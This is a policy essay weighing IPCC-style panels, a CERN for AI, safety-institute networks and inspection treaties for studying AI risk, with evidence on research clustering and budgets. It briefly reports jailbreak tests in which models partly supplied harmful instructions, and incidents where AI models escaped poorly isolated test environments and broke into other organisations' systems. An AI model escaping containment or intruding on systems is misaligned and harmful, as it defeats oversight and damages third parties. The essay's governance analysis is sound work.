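Frazier concludes from CERN and the IPCC that independent research needs deliberate protection, that expensive research needs countries to keep pooling their resources, and that frontier research benefits from experts from all over the world.

The advice about independence suits either kind of body, although its main suggestion is to copy CERN and forbid commercial research in the founding document. That ban would do very little for a panel that reads papers, though it would matter a great deal to a laboratory. The IPCC's safeguards, such as repeated reviews and rules on authors' conflicts of interest, would protect a panel more.

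As an example of pooling, Frazier cites the countries that combined their resources to create CERN and promised to keep paying every year. His example from the IPCC is experts combining their attention and knowledge, but he has already argued that an AI body could not count on experts to volunteer their time. For expertise, he again cites CERN, whose members eventually closed their national colliders because particle physics worked better on a large scale. He also praises the exchange of knowledge that comes from having physicists in one place, a benefit of laboratories that he has conceded an assessment body would largely lack.

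So two of the three lessons recommend things that Frazier doubts governments will do for AI. He isn't quite contradicting himself, because he offers the lessons to any international initiative on AI risk and says that it will have to be something new. He prefers the IPCC model because of what governments might accept, while the lessons describe what good research needs. One could reconcile the two by starting with an assessment body and hoping that governments would pool more as they came to trust it. The IPCC is not an encouraging precedent, since it still does no research of its own after more than three decades. Frazier makes a good case that an IPCC for AI is easier to set up than a CERN for AI, but his lessons do not show that it would do the job better.

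### A panel led by scientists

Frazier wants governments to take part because those left out would have more reason to refuse to act on the findings. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, which Mustafa Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues put forward in October 2023, would have kept governments at a greater distance. It describes a "science-led and expert-driven" body, free of political interference. The group that proposed it included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

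The panel's experts would regularly assess what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and when they might reach particular milestones. They would deal only with safety and security, and would start with fact-finding alone. If there was no agreed way to measure a danger, they would help develop one. The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy. It would protect companies' intellectual property to encourage them to share detailed information. Government safety institutes, which test AI models and study their risks, would do the research.

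A panel like this could work faster than the IPCC, since it would not have to negotiate every sentence with delegates. Critics of scientist-led panels generally object to their independence from governments. American officials resisted a climate body run by scientists alone, and Frazier expects a similar reaction to an AI body that gave governments no control. After the 2024 meeting of experts in which Carnegie and Oxford took part, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* against a purely technical, scientist-led process within the UN. They argue that it might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving the UN's member states.

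Neither objection mentions Suleyman's panel, and the warning about the UN applies only if the UN hosts it, but the general difficulty applies wherever the panel is based. Suleyman and colleagues expect that including experts from around the world will make governments trust the research, but a government can easily distrust a report that one of its citizens helped to write. They recognise some of this, listing long-term funding, international buy-in, governance and how to avoid politicisation among the matters still unsettled. The panel would also depend on companies for detailed information while assessing the dangers of their products, which could compromise its independence as much as any government could.

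Giving governments a larger role would not satisfy everyone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* attacked the advisory panel that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced after the Bletchley summit. It called the plan "a bad idea" and described the IPCC's assessments as "supposedly authoritative". People who distrust the IPCC are unlikely to trust an AI panel modeled on it.

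### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues want scientists to lead one report outside the UN, and the UN to produce a different one with its member states. They reason that a single report cannot be both quick enough for the scientists and inclusive enough for the governments.

Governments may disagree about whether the body should cover the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing the benefits as about the dangers. In 2024, the Irish representative on the advisory panel for Bengio's report on AI safety complained that the general tone of the interim version was "excessively negative". A report that also covered the benefits might attract more countries, but it would take longer and give them more to disagree about. Governments that cared most about the dangers, such as the British and American ones,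 might feel that the report neglected their concerns.

The UN report would take the broad approach. Scientists and governments would write it together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, with working groups on different subjects so that every member finds something relevant. Pouget and colleagues value the negotiations themselves, because the officials who take part will meet again in other discussions of AI. They accept that the report will be slow to produce and less scientifically independent. They warn that a full copy of the IPCC may be too ambitious, since later attempts to imitate it have been less successful.

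Pouget and colleagues consider two other UN-linked bodies as models. IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity, also asks governments to approve its summaries but usually examines them in less detail. It draws on government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as academic papers. This flexibility has made its work less consistent and less relevant to policy. UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, gives governments a smaller role. They supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. Pouget and colleagues think this would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR has only 31 countries on its committee and avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

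The expert report would appear at least once a year and cover only the risks of the most advanced AI. An international group of independent academics would have the final say over the text, while governments might only endorse the questions. The authors would conduct no new studies, but they would have to judge the quality of their sources themselves, because much important AI research appears without peer review. They could also describe possible future developments, a subject governments would be tempted to fight over.

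This report would build on the one that Bengio chairs, but would have a permanent home and a long-term budget. The British government set up Bengio's report with an initial mandate of one year and decided its procedures alone. Pouget and colleagues compare three possible hosts. The network of AI safety institutes has technical knowledge and contacts with companies, but it has few members, mostly rich countries on good terms with each other. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mainly wealthy countries, has long produced annual expert reports, but it would struggle to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from many countries, is less politically contentious but often has to raise money project by project. Pouget and colleagues lean slightly towards the OECD as the more reliable choice, but don't claim that any of the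 three is ideal.

They would connect the two reports loosely. The UN could formally request the expert report each year as material for its own, and some scientists might work on both. With a closer connection, a quarrel among governments could delay the annual report or put pressure on its authors to change their findings. They point out that a good report can influence the UN without any formal arrangement. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate economics commissioned by the British government, did so.

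This division of labour makes sense for the health ministry that wants to know whether a new AI system could help someone make a pathogen. The expert report might give it a provisional answer within a year. The UN report would come too late to help the ministry, but it could establish what all governments accept before they negotiate common rules. But a government that disliked the experts' answer could say it was waiting for the UN's. The two reports would also compete for the same scarce experts, and Frazier doubts they would volunteer even for one.

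If only one process were possible, Pouget and colleagues think a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. It would have to combine the two jobs they would rather keep separate.

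## Other answers: national institutes, inspection and mixed bodies

An assessment panel needs somebody else to run the experiments. Suleyman and colleagues would leave that to national AI safety institutes. If the institutes worked together well enough, governments might not need an international laboratory. Others object to both the panel and the laboratory because they want governments to agree on limits and send in inspectors before spending years on science. A single body could also combine the two functions, so that its panel could order an experiment when the published evidence was insufficient.

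### A network of national institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments said they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. That November their institutes met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. The United States was the first chair, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

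The members promised research, joint testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and help for countries with less expertise. These promises are loose, since members "plan" to share results "as appropriate" and the statement creates no common budget or staff.

They have since published three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they could run the same test in the same way. They used public benchmarks that included school mathematics and questions in fourteen languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute acknowledges that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models to reveal much. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that even minor differences in method could affect the results.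 Two governments could therefore publish different scores for the same model simply because they used different settings.

In February 2025 the members tested whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which started with 699 English prompts on topics such as violent crime, money laundering and plagiarism. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, and Singapore ran them on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

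The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The safeguards were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they ran the test only once in each language and had few people to check the answers.

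The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models had pass rates of about 57 and 35 per cent in their best languages. The best scores in the earlier conversational tests were about 99 per cent. UK AISI warns that those tests used different models and data, so the drop only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

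Its findings about the tests themselves are firmer. The two models used as graders disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were usually too lenient. In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into faults in the test software on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the scores may have understated their ability. A government that used such a score to declare a model harmless could make a serious mistake.

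All this is much less useful to the health ministry that wants to know about pathogens than to other testers, because none of the exercises covered them and the two later reports hide which model produced which result.

The work was also unevenly shared. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each of the ten members did and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent tests, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice its mistakes in those languages had little control over it. Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running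 a model either. The documents do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to.

The United States did not take part in the agent tests, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the network. Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), have continued on a smaller scale with a joint evaluation of how agents leak data during ordinary use.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, and the United States remained a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities". The new name omits the word "safety", and the purpose is narrower. In 2024 the members wanted to understand the risks of AI and suggest ways to reduce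 them. They now describe their purpose as finding agreed ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

They have made some progress on this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 members had agreed that testers should state their purpose in advance, publish enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled whether a test should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. In July they completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as advice for independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best.

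The network is cheap, already exists, and lets each member keep its secrets and its own arrangements with companies. But nobody is responsible for making sure that important experiments get done. If all ten institutes decide a pathogen study is too expensive or too awkward, the network has no budget to pay for it and no authority to request it.

### The case for inspection first

People who would put inspection first think the main obstacle to AI safety is that governments lack the will and the means to enforce limits, not that there is too little research. They think a catastrophe could be only months or years away, and they regard a CERN for AI as a distraction.

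They argue that the phrase covers several institutions, and that the likely ones would do little good. The leading companies could pause, stop competing and develop AI in one joint project, much as Brundage has suggested. This might make AI much safer, but the companies are very unlikely to agree to it. Europe could build a public laboratory to make its own models, an idea that is politically attractive because it promises independence from American technology. Without a pause, though, the laboratory would probably remain two or three generations behind the leading companies and could do little to change their behaviour. Governments could also set up a centre to study and test models, but if its scientists found that a model was dangerous, the company could still release it.

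Supporters of a treaty say the effort should go into agreeing on "red lines", things that no developer may do or let its systems do. A verification body would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They say international rules have often developed in this order. Governments signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985, agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and tightened them as experts reviewed the evidence.

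The nuclear example fits less well. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and the treaty then added a large new task for an agency that already had staff and experience. The ozone example shows that a treaty can come first, but its members still needed scientists to tell them whether the limits were strict enough.

The argument works best against laboratories that would mainly build competitive models. It supports the alternative less well, because a binding treaty may be as unrealistic as a merger of the companies. The treaty would require governments that will not share a computing centre to let foreign inspectors into their own. It helps that the heads of several leading AI companies have said they favour something like the IAEA, but they have not yet had to accept inspections by such a body.

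Some advocates have worked out what such a treaty would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and of its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development. The present network, whose members only "plan" to share results, would have to change greatly to take on this role.

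Inspection also has limits, as nuclear precedents show. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage explains that inspectors would need to know where the biggest data centres are and be able to visit them. He thinks Iran's example shows that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An article in Lawfare gives a similar warning, based on the experience of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart in Iran, Syria and Russia.

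### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for an international body with a narrower role. It would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, the scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They want developers to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments work on formal rules.

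The scientists were responding to recent events. AI models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, six leading technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, but the scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

An earlier group of scientists proposed that countries first set up national authorities to deal with AI incidents, and that these authorities cooperate (Fortune, 2024). In the long term, an international body would make sure that states registered models and set "tripwires" for dangerous ones.

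Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the 2026 letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly show bad engineering rather than an existential danger from AI. The signatories accept part of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The disagreement matters less here than it would for a treaty banning superintelligence, because a containment standard is a sensible remedy for bad engineering too. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, raised a different objection a few days before the letter appeared, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

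The registry would help scientists as well as inspectors. AI researchers could use reports of real escapes to design better evaluations, much as crash-test engineers use accident reports. The registry would also give an assessment panel evidence that companies might otherwise keep to themselves.

### Inspectors need something to measure

The main reply to the inspection-first argument is that inspectors cannot enforce a limit until scientists agree how to tell when a developer has crossed it. Training computation can be counted, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

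A limit on dangerous abilities would be closer to what governments care about, but it would be harder to check. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Judging by the network's exercises, an inspector might report that a model has exceeded the limit, and the developer might then repeat the test with slightly different settings and get a different result. Each side could defend its own result.

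Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026, apparently with part of this problem in mind. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it would develop benchmarks for AI risk with help from the US government.

Supporters of inspection have two reasonable answers. Some would require developers to prove their models safe, so that poor tests would delay the developer rather than the regulator. This protects the public better, but it may amount to a ban if no test can prove safety. Others point out that a trusted institution takes longer to create than a test. In a blog post, cknoll (2026) suggests founding the verification body now, with a first legal duty to develop its methods.

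The reply is also a weak objection to the October letter, because an inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet without knowing exactly how dangerous the model on it is. Somebody still has to decide which models count as "cyber-capable", but a mistake there would only inconvenience a developer, whereas a mistaken ban could end a product. Governments could therefore begin with containment and incident reports while scientists work on measuring models' abilities.

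### A panel that can commission experiments

Some proposals combine inspection with a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a plan by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, in which an agency would monitor large-scale computing and a CERN for AI would centralise the training of frontier models. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Scholefield and colleagues describe other plans under which only an international laboratory could train models above a certain size. These plans need both a treaty and a huge laboratory, so they face the political difficulties of each.

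A smaller combination would add experiments to an assessment panel. Suleyman's panel would partly do this, since it would help develop measurements where none existed. A fuller version might combine a panel of about thirty scientists, paid for part of their time, with a permanent technical unit of about fifty people. Fifty is a rough guess, but Vij and colleagues' report lists 46 contributors for one modest exercise.

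Each year the panel would assess the published research, list the important questions it could not answer, and choose two or three of them for experiments. The French institute offers a good rule for choosing, which is to identify before starting whose decision the result will inform and which results would change that decision.

The health ministry's question would be a strong candidate. Scholefield and colleagues point out that a model that does well on published tests of biology questions cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. They cite the researcher Righetti's suggestion of a randomised controlled trial. The panel could commission a safe version, in which untrained volunteers attempted laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, half using the model and the internet and half only the internet. The difference in success between the two groups would show how much practical help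 the model gave.

The technical unit would design the trial with outside biologists and pay two institutes in different countries to run it separately. It would have enough compute to repeat some of the analysis and to lend to institutes that have none. It would not train frontier models or sell anything.

Governments would set the budget for five years at a time and agree on the broad subjects, but would have no say over individual experiments. A committee of panel members would choose the experiments and supervise the head of the technical unit. Committee members could not write the chapter assessing the results, because they would be judging their own work. A company could correct factual errors and ask the unit to withhold dangerous details, but could not prevent publication.

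Adan and colleagues' findings suggest two further rules. An institute that designs a test should have direct access to the model and be able to run the test itself, so that Kenya would not have to hand its fraud tasks to another country. The unit should secure computing time for a whole project before the project starts. Otherwise, a company or government that supplied the computers could withdraw them if it disliked the early results.

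This body would remove the worst weakness of the assessment model, its dependence on whatever studies other people choose to do, but it would still be slow. The trial might take a year, by which time the company could have replaced the AI model, and governments would add further delay if they insisted on approving the summary line by line.

It would also avoid some of the laboratory's problems. It would cost far less than a shared computing centre on the scale the Centre for Future Generations wants, and its members would not have to agree on one large programme of research. With no models to sell, it would have no commercial conflict of interest. But scientists contracted to answer one question would lose much of the freedom that Frazier values in open-ended research, the freedom to follow up a surprising result.

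Having its own laboratory would not give an international body access to AI models. The IAEA has a laboratory near Vienna and also sends samples to approved laboratories in member states, but it can collect those samples because states have signed agreements to admit its inspectors. A panel without such agreements would have to ask companies, and sometimes their governments, for access to the models. CNA reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving even the British institute early access.

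## Does gathering researchers in one place improve research on AI risk?

A panel with a small technical unit could commission experiments, but most of its scientists would stay where they are. Frazier thinks something would be lost if the leading experts did not work side by side, though he doesn't estimate how much. Economists who study why companies and inventors cluster in cities usually give three reasons. Neighbours can share equipment that none of them could afford alone. It is easier to find the right specialist for a project in a large group. People who see each other every day also learn from each other, often without planning to.

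Of these benefits, only learning through daily contact requires researchers to keep working in the same building. A shared machine has to be in one place, but researchers may be able to use it from home. They may need to meet only once to find a collaborator.

### What CERN shows

CERN's member states had to share one collider because they could not each build a section and run it at home. But physicists did not have to work in one place to analyse the collision data, which are much easier to divide. Frazier counts 170 data centres in 36 countries that take part in the analysis.

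CERN probably helps with matching too, since an experiment there can recruit detector builders, programmers and theorists from all over the world. It is harder to say how much physicists learn from being there. Many do visit, presumably because they find it useful, but there is no similar laboratory whose users all work remotely to compare it with. People who cite CERN as proof that AI researchers should work together in one place are relying on this benefit, which is the hardest part of its record to check.

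### Scientists who had to move

Good scientists tend to choose places that already have good scientists, and they might have done just as well elsewhere. Comparing busy research centres with quiet ones therefore doesn't show whether gathering researchers improves their work. Economists have instead looked for events that moved scientists for reasons unrelated to their research.

One such event was the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, the campus moved its laboratories in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to go. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, matched 39,527 papers to 328 laboratories. He then compared how often pairs of laboratories published together before and after a move, using other pairs to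 allow for general changes over time. The moves put 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248.

Two laboratories were 3.5 times as likely to do joint research once they shared a building. In an average year only 0.4 per cent of all pairs published together, so a 3.5-fold increase would bring the figure to 1.4 per cent. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, such as laboratories that worked on different subjects. Moving apart again had no significant effect on whether two laboratories collaborated. This suggests that the shared building mattered mainly because people met there and could then keep working together from a distance.

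Daily contact also seems to have affected the quality of the work. When neighbouring laboratories collaborated, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper among the most-cited quarter. They probably also produced more weak papers, although Catalini is less sure of this because he could not count projects that the scientists never published. He thinks that because nearby colleagues can work together easily, they try ideas they would otherwise have skipped and put more effort into their best ones. After two laboratories were separated, the pattern reversed and their research interests became less similar.

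Pairs of laboratories were on average about 170 metres apart, a walk of two or three minutes, but this was evidently enough to keep some scientists from meeting. An AI laboratory that put its biologists and computer scientists in separate buildings might lose much of the benefit of bringing them together.

In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) studied whether scientists published less or did less influential work after losing colleagues. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed between 13 and 18 per cent of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities, most of them because they were Jewish. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody. Waldinger followed the scientists who remained at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938.

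In an earlier version of *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that scientists became less productive after losing local colleagues, even those in the same specialism. Losing a co-author did reduce productivity. Physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 12.5 per cent less productive, and chemists 16.5 per cent, if the two had published together in the previous four years. Scientists who lost a very good co-author also produced less of the work they did without that person. In the published version, Waldinger again reported that even outstanding scientists did not make their local colleagues more productive.

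Doctoral students were an exception. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local professors mattered a great deal to these students, who did not yet have a professional network elsewhere. An AI laboratory might therefore do more good by training students than by gathering eminent professors, who already have such networks.

### Why the studies disagree

Evidence from American patent records is more favourable to clusters. Inventors who move to a city with more inventors in their field then produce more patents. The increase begins after the move, which makes it less likely that their output was already rising. The effect is modest, as doubling the size of the cluster raises an inventor's output by a little under 5 per cent.

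That still conflicts with Waldinger's finding that local colleagues made no difference. One possible reason is that a cluster gives inventors in companies things that professors don't need, such as specialised suppliers and a choice of employers. Another is that a professor's closest collaborators may be in other cities. Waldinger cites research by Azoulay and colleagues on life scientists whose co-authors died. The survivors became less productive, but the loss was no greater if the two had worked in the same place.

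Catalini's result conflicts less with Waldinger's than it seems to. Catalini measured whether particular pairs of laboratories worked together, and a laboratory that starts working with a new neighbour may have less time for others. During the moves, the laboratories at Jussieu did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on the campus and a larger share on their own. Being close changed whom scientists worked with, but it didn't make the campus as a whole more collaborative. Catalini reasonably suspects that this was partly because the asbestos removal determined which laboratories became neighbours, so they were not always well matched. A new AI laboratory could presumably make better choices about whom to put together.

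Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, concludes that physical proximity matters for starting and strengthening working relationships, but much less for continuing them.

In *Spatial Diversity in Invention*, Nicholas found a similar pattern among American companies with laboratories in the 1920s. A quarter of the inventors who assigned patents to these companies lived more than 30 miles from the nearest company laboratory. The distant inventors' patents tended to be more significant, chiefly when the inventors lived near a different large city. These inventors seem to have brought in ideas that the companies' own staff didn't have.

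None of the scientists in these studies worked on AI. Waldinger's scientists wrote letters to each other, and he expects local colleagues to matter even less now that communication is easier. AI researchers can share code and results in seconds, which also suggests they have less need to be in one place. But research on AI risk is young and mixes fields that have had little to do with each other. A virologist, a machine learning engineer and a statistician have to work together to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and they rarely attend the same conferences. Catalini found the largest gains from sharing a location among scientists who, like these, were otherwise unlikely to meet.

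An international body could introduce researchers to one another without employing them all. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes. Pairs who had shared a room were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together. IPCC authors already meet in person from time to time, so even an assessment body gets some of the effects of gathering researchers in one place. It could get more by inviting authors to stay for a few months.

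### What has to be in one place

AI has no exact equivalent of the collider. Large training runs come closest, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and work best at one site or a few, but the researchers can be anywhere. The planners of America's National AI Research Resource expected about 19,000 people to use its computers and data through a secure cloud service, on some 2,300 projects. They expected it to cost a little under $1 billion a year after an initial $2.6 billion, which is roughly $50,000 per user each year.

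Model weights are harder to share safely than CERN's collider because a visitor could carry out a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company might therefore insist that outsiders examine its weights only in a guarded building, on computers with no outside connection. Many evaluations need only remote access, so a minority of the staff would need to work in the guarded building, and several countries could each have one.

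Such a building might also be a poor place to learn from colleagues. If the laboratory divided sensitive information among its researchers, as Ho and colleagues suggest, they couldn't discuss their most interesting work with each other. Security is the strongest practical reason for putting researchers on one site, but it limits the casual conversation that is supposed to make the site productive.

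### What each budget would buy

Even if the researchers could work from anywhere, they would need enough compute. Frazier reports that the United States withdrew $2 million from the IPCC in 2017, nearly half of the panel's annual operating expenses, which were therefore a little over $4 million. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year (roughly $1.5 billion). The laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations wants would cost about €10–12 billion a year (perhaps $12–14 billion). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of roughly $725 billion for 2026.

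The table shows what would happen if each organisation spent its whole budget on AI chips. It assumes a price of $50,000 per chip, including a share of the building, cooling and network.

| Budget | Annual sum | Share of the four companies' spending | Chips it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2017 | $4 million | 0.0006% | 80 |
| CERN | $1.5 billion | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | $12–14 billion | 1.7–1.9% | 240,000–280,000 |
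| The four companies | $725 billion | 100% | 14.5 million |

Together, the four companies would spend CERN's annual budget in about 18 hours and the proposed laboratory's in about a week. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since the companies also build warehouses and use many of their chips to serve customers. Even so, a laboratory with CERN's budget could not expect to keep up with them in training frontier models. The Centre's laboratory could afford some serious training runs, but each company would spend on average about fourteen times as much.

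Testing a model takes far less computation than training it. Training a model with N weights on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words, requires about 6ND arithmetic operations. Running the finished model requires about 2N operations per token, so tests that use T tokens require about 2NT. Training therefore takes about 3D/T times as much computation as testing.

Suppose a company trained its model on 20 trillion tokens. A laboratory then gives the model 1,500 tasks, about as many as Singapore used in its tests of agents, and repeats each one 100 times. If every attempt uses 100,000 tokens, the tests use 15 billion tokens. Training the model took 4,000 times as much computation as these tests. If the training cost $1 billion, the tests would cost about $250,000, or perhaps several times that, because chips often run a model less efficiently than they train one.

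A laboratory that only tested and studied models might employ 300 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, and rent 5,000 chips all year at $3 an hour each. The staff would cost $90 million and the chips about $131 million. The total, around $220 million, is roughly 15 per cent of CERN's budget and less than 2 per cent of what the Centre's laboratory would spend in a year. A fifty-person technical unit with proportionally fewer chips would cost about $37 million, which is still nearly nine times what the IPCC spent in 2017. Researchers who wanted to invent safer ways of training would need more money because they would have to train models repeatedly, but they could begin with small ones.

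Some historical evidence supports spending on people first. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with those of Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lastingly reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department eventually recovered. This is consistent with his finding that scientists who lost colleagues remained as productive as before, since the department still lost the work of those who left. But on the Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger cautions that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. A lack of chips also hinders an AI researcher more than a damaged building hindered a chemist in 1944.

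### Taking safety researchers from companies

The 300 people may be harder to recruit than the $220 million is to raise. Some would come from the companies that build frontier models, and Ho and colleagues fear that they might do more good by staying there. People who work beside the developers understand how the models are made and can object when a colleague proposes something reckless. If being close to colleagues matters, this is a reason to leave safety researchers at those companies.

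Whether it is worthwhile to move a researcher to an international laboratory depends on how many developers use the results. Suppose she works for a company that serves 30 per cent of the world's AI users, and her work improves only that company's models. At the laboratory she would publish her methods, and companies serving 80 per cent of users might adopt them. If they did, the move would do more good as long as her work stayed more than 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, as effective as before. The threshold would be higher if her company already published her research. The calculation also leaves out the influence she might have had on her employer, such as persuading it to delay a release.

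A laboratory might also bring new people into the field. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the fields of chemistry where refugees from Germany worked. This was mainly because the refugees attracted other researchers to those fields. They did not make the chemists already there more productive. A few well-known scientists at an AI laboratory could have a similar effect, although it would take years and AI companies could also hire the newcomers.

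An international laboratory might draw most of its recruits from universities and national AI safety institutes, because AI companies pay far more than a public laboratory could. The institutes would lose people who already test models for governments, and the universities would lose teachers. Waldinger's evidence suggests that the universities' doctoral students would suffer most. The laboratory could make up for some of this by training doctoral students itself.

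Ho and colleagues think the problem may shrink if AI safety becomes a profession separate from building models, as auditing is separate from running a business. Until then, the joint appointments they propose could help. The laboratories at Jussieu kept collaborating after they moved apart, so a researcher who spent a year at an international laboratory could probably keep working with it after returning to her company. She might need to go back from time to time, because the Jussieu laboratories' interests did drift apart.

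A researcher with a joint appointment may know about an unreleased model that her company has forbidden her to discuss, while working beside someone from its main competitor. She also shouldn't judge her own company's models, though she knows them best. She could help design the tests and leave others to run them and interpret the results.

The laboratory would still need some permanent staff. Frazier notes that the engineers who run crash tests for American insurers have been in their jobs for decades on average, and that a tester who leaves after a year takes a good deal of experience with them. An AI laboratory could copy CERN's mixture of staff and visitors on a much smaller scale, with a few dozen permanent testers and engineers and a larger number of researchers visiting for a project.

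## Is there enough open evidence to assess?

An assessment body avoids most of these staffing problems because its authors keep their jobs elsewhere. But it can report only what others have found and chosen to publish. Climate scientists publish nearly everything an assessment needs, whereas AI companies keep much of the important evidence about their models private.

### Why the IPCC has so much to read

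The IPCC's authors can start from the records of weather stations, ships, buoys and satellites, most of which are public. Several research groups separately calculate the world's average temperature from these records, so a mistake by one group tends to show up when they compare results. Climate modelling centres also run the same set of experiments and share the output, so scientists who have never run a climate model can look for faults in one.

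Companies have sometimes kept climate research to themselves too. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years afterwards. The IPCC could still assess climate change without Exxon's files, because other scientists could study the same atmosphere.

The owner of a frontier model knows what data went into it, how it behaved in internal tests and how customers use it, while outsiders mostly see its answers. In 2025, 91 per cent of notable AI models came from private companies, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

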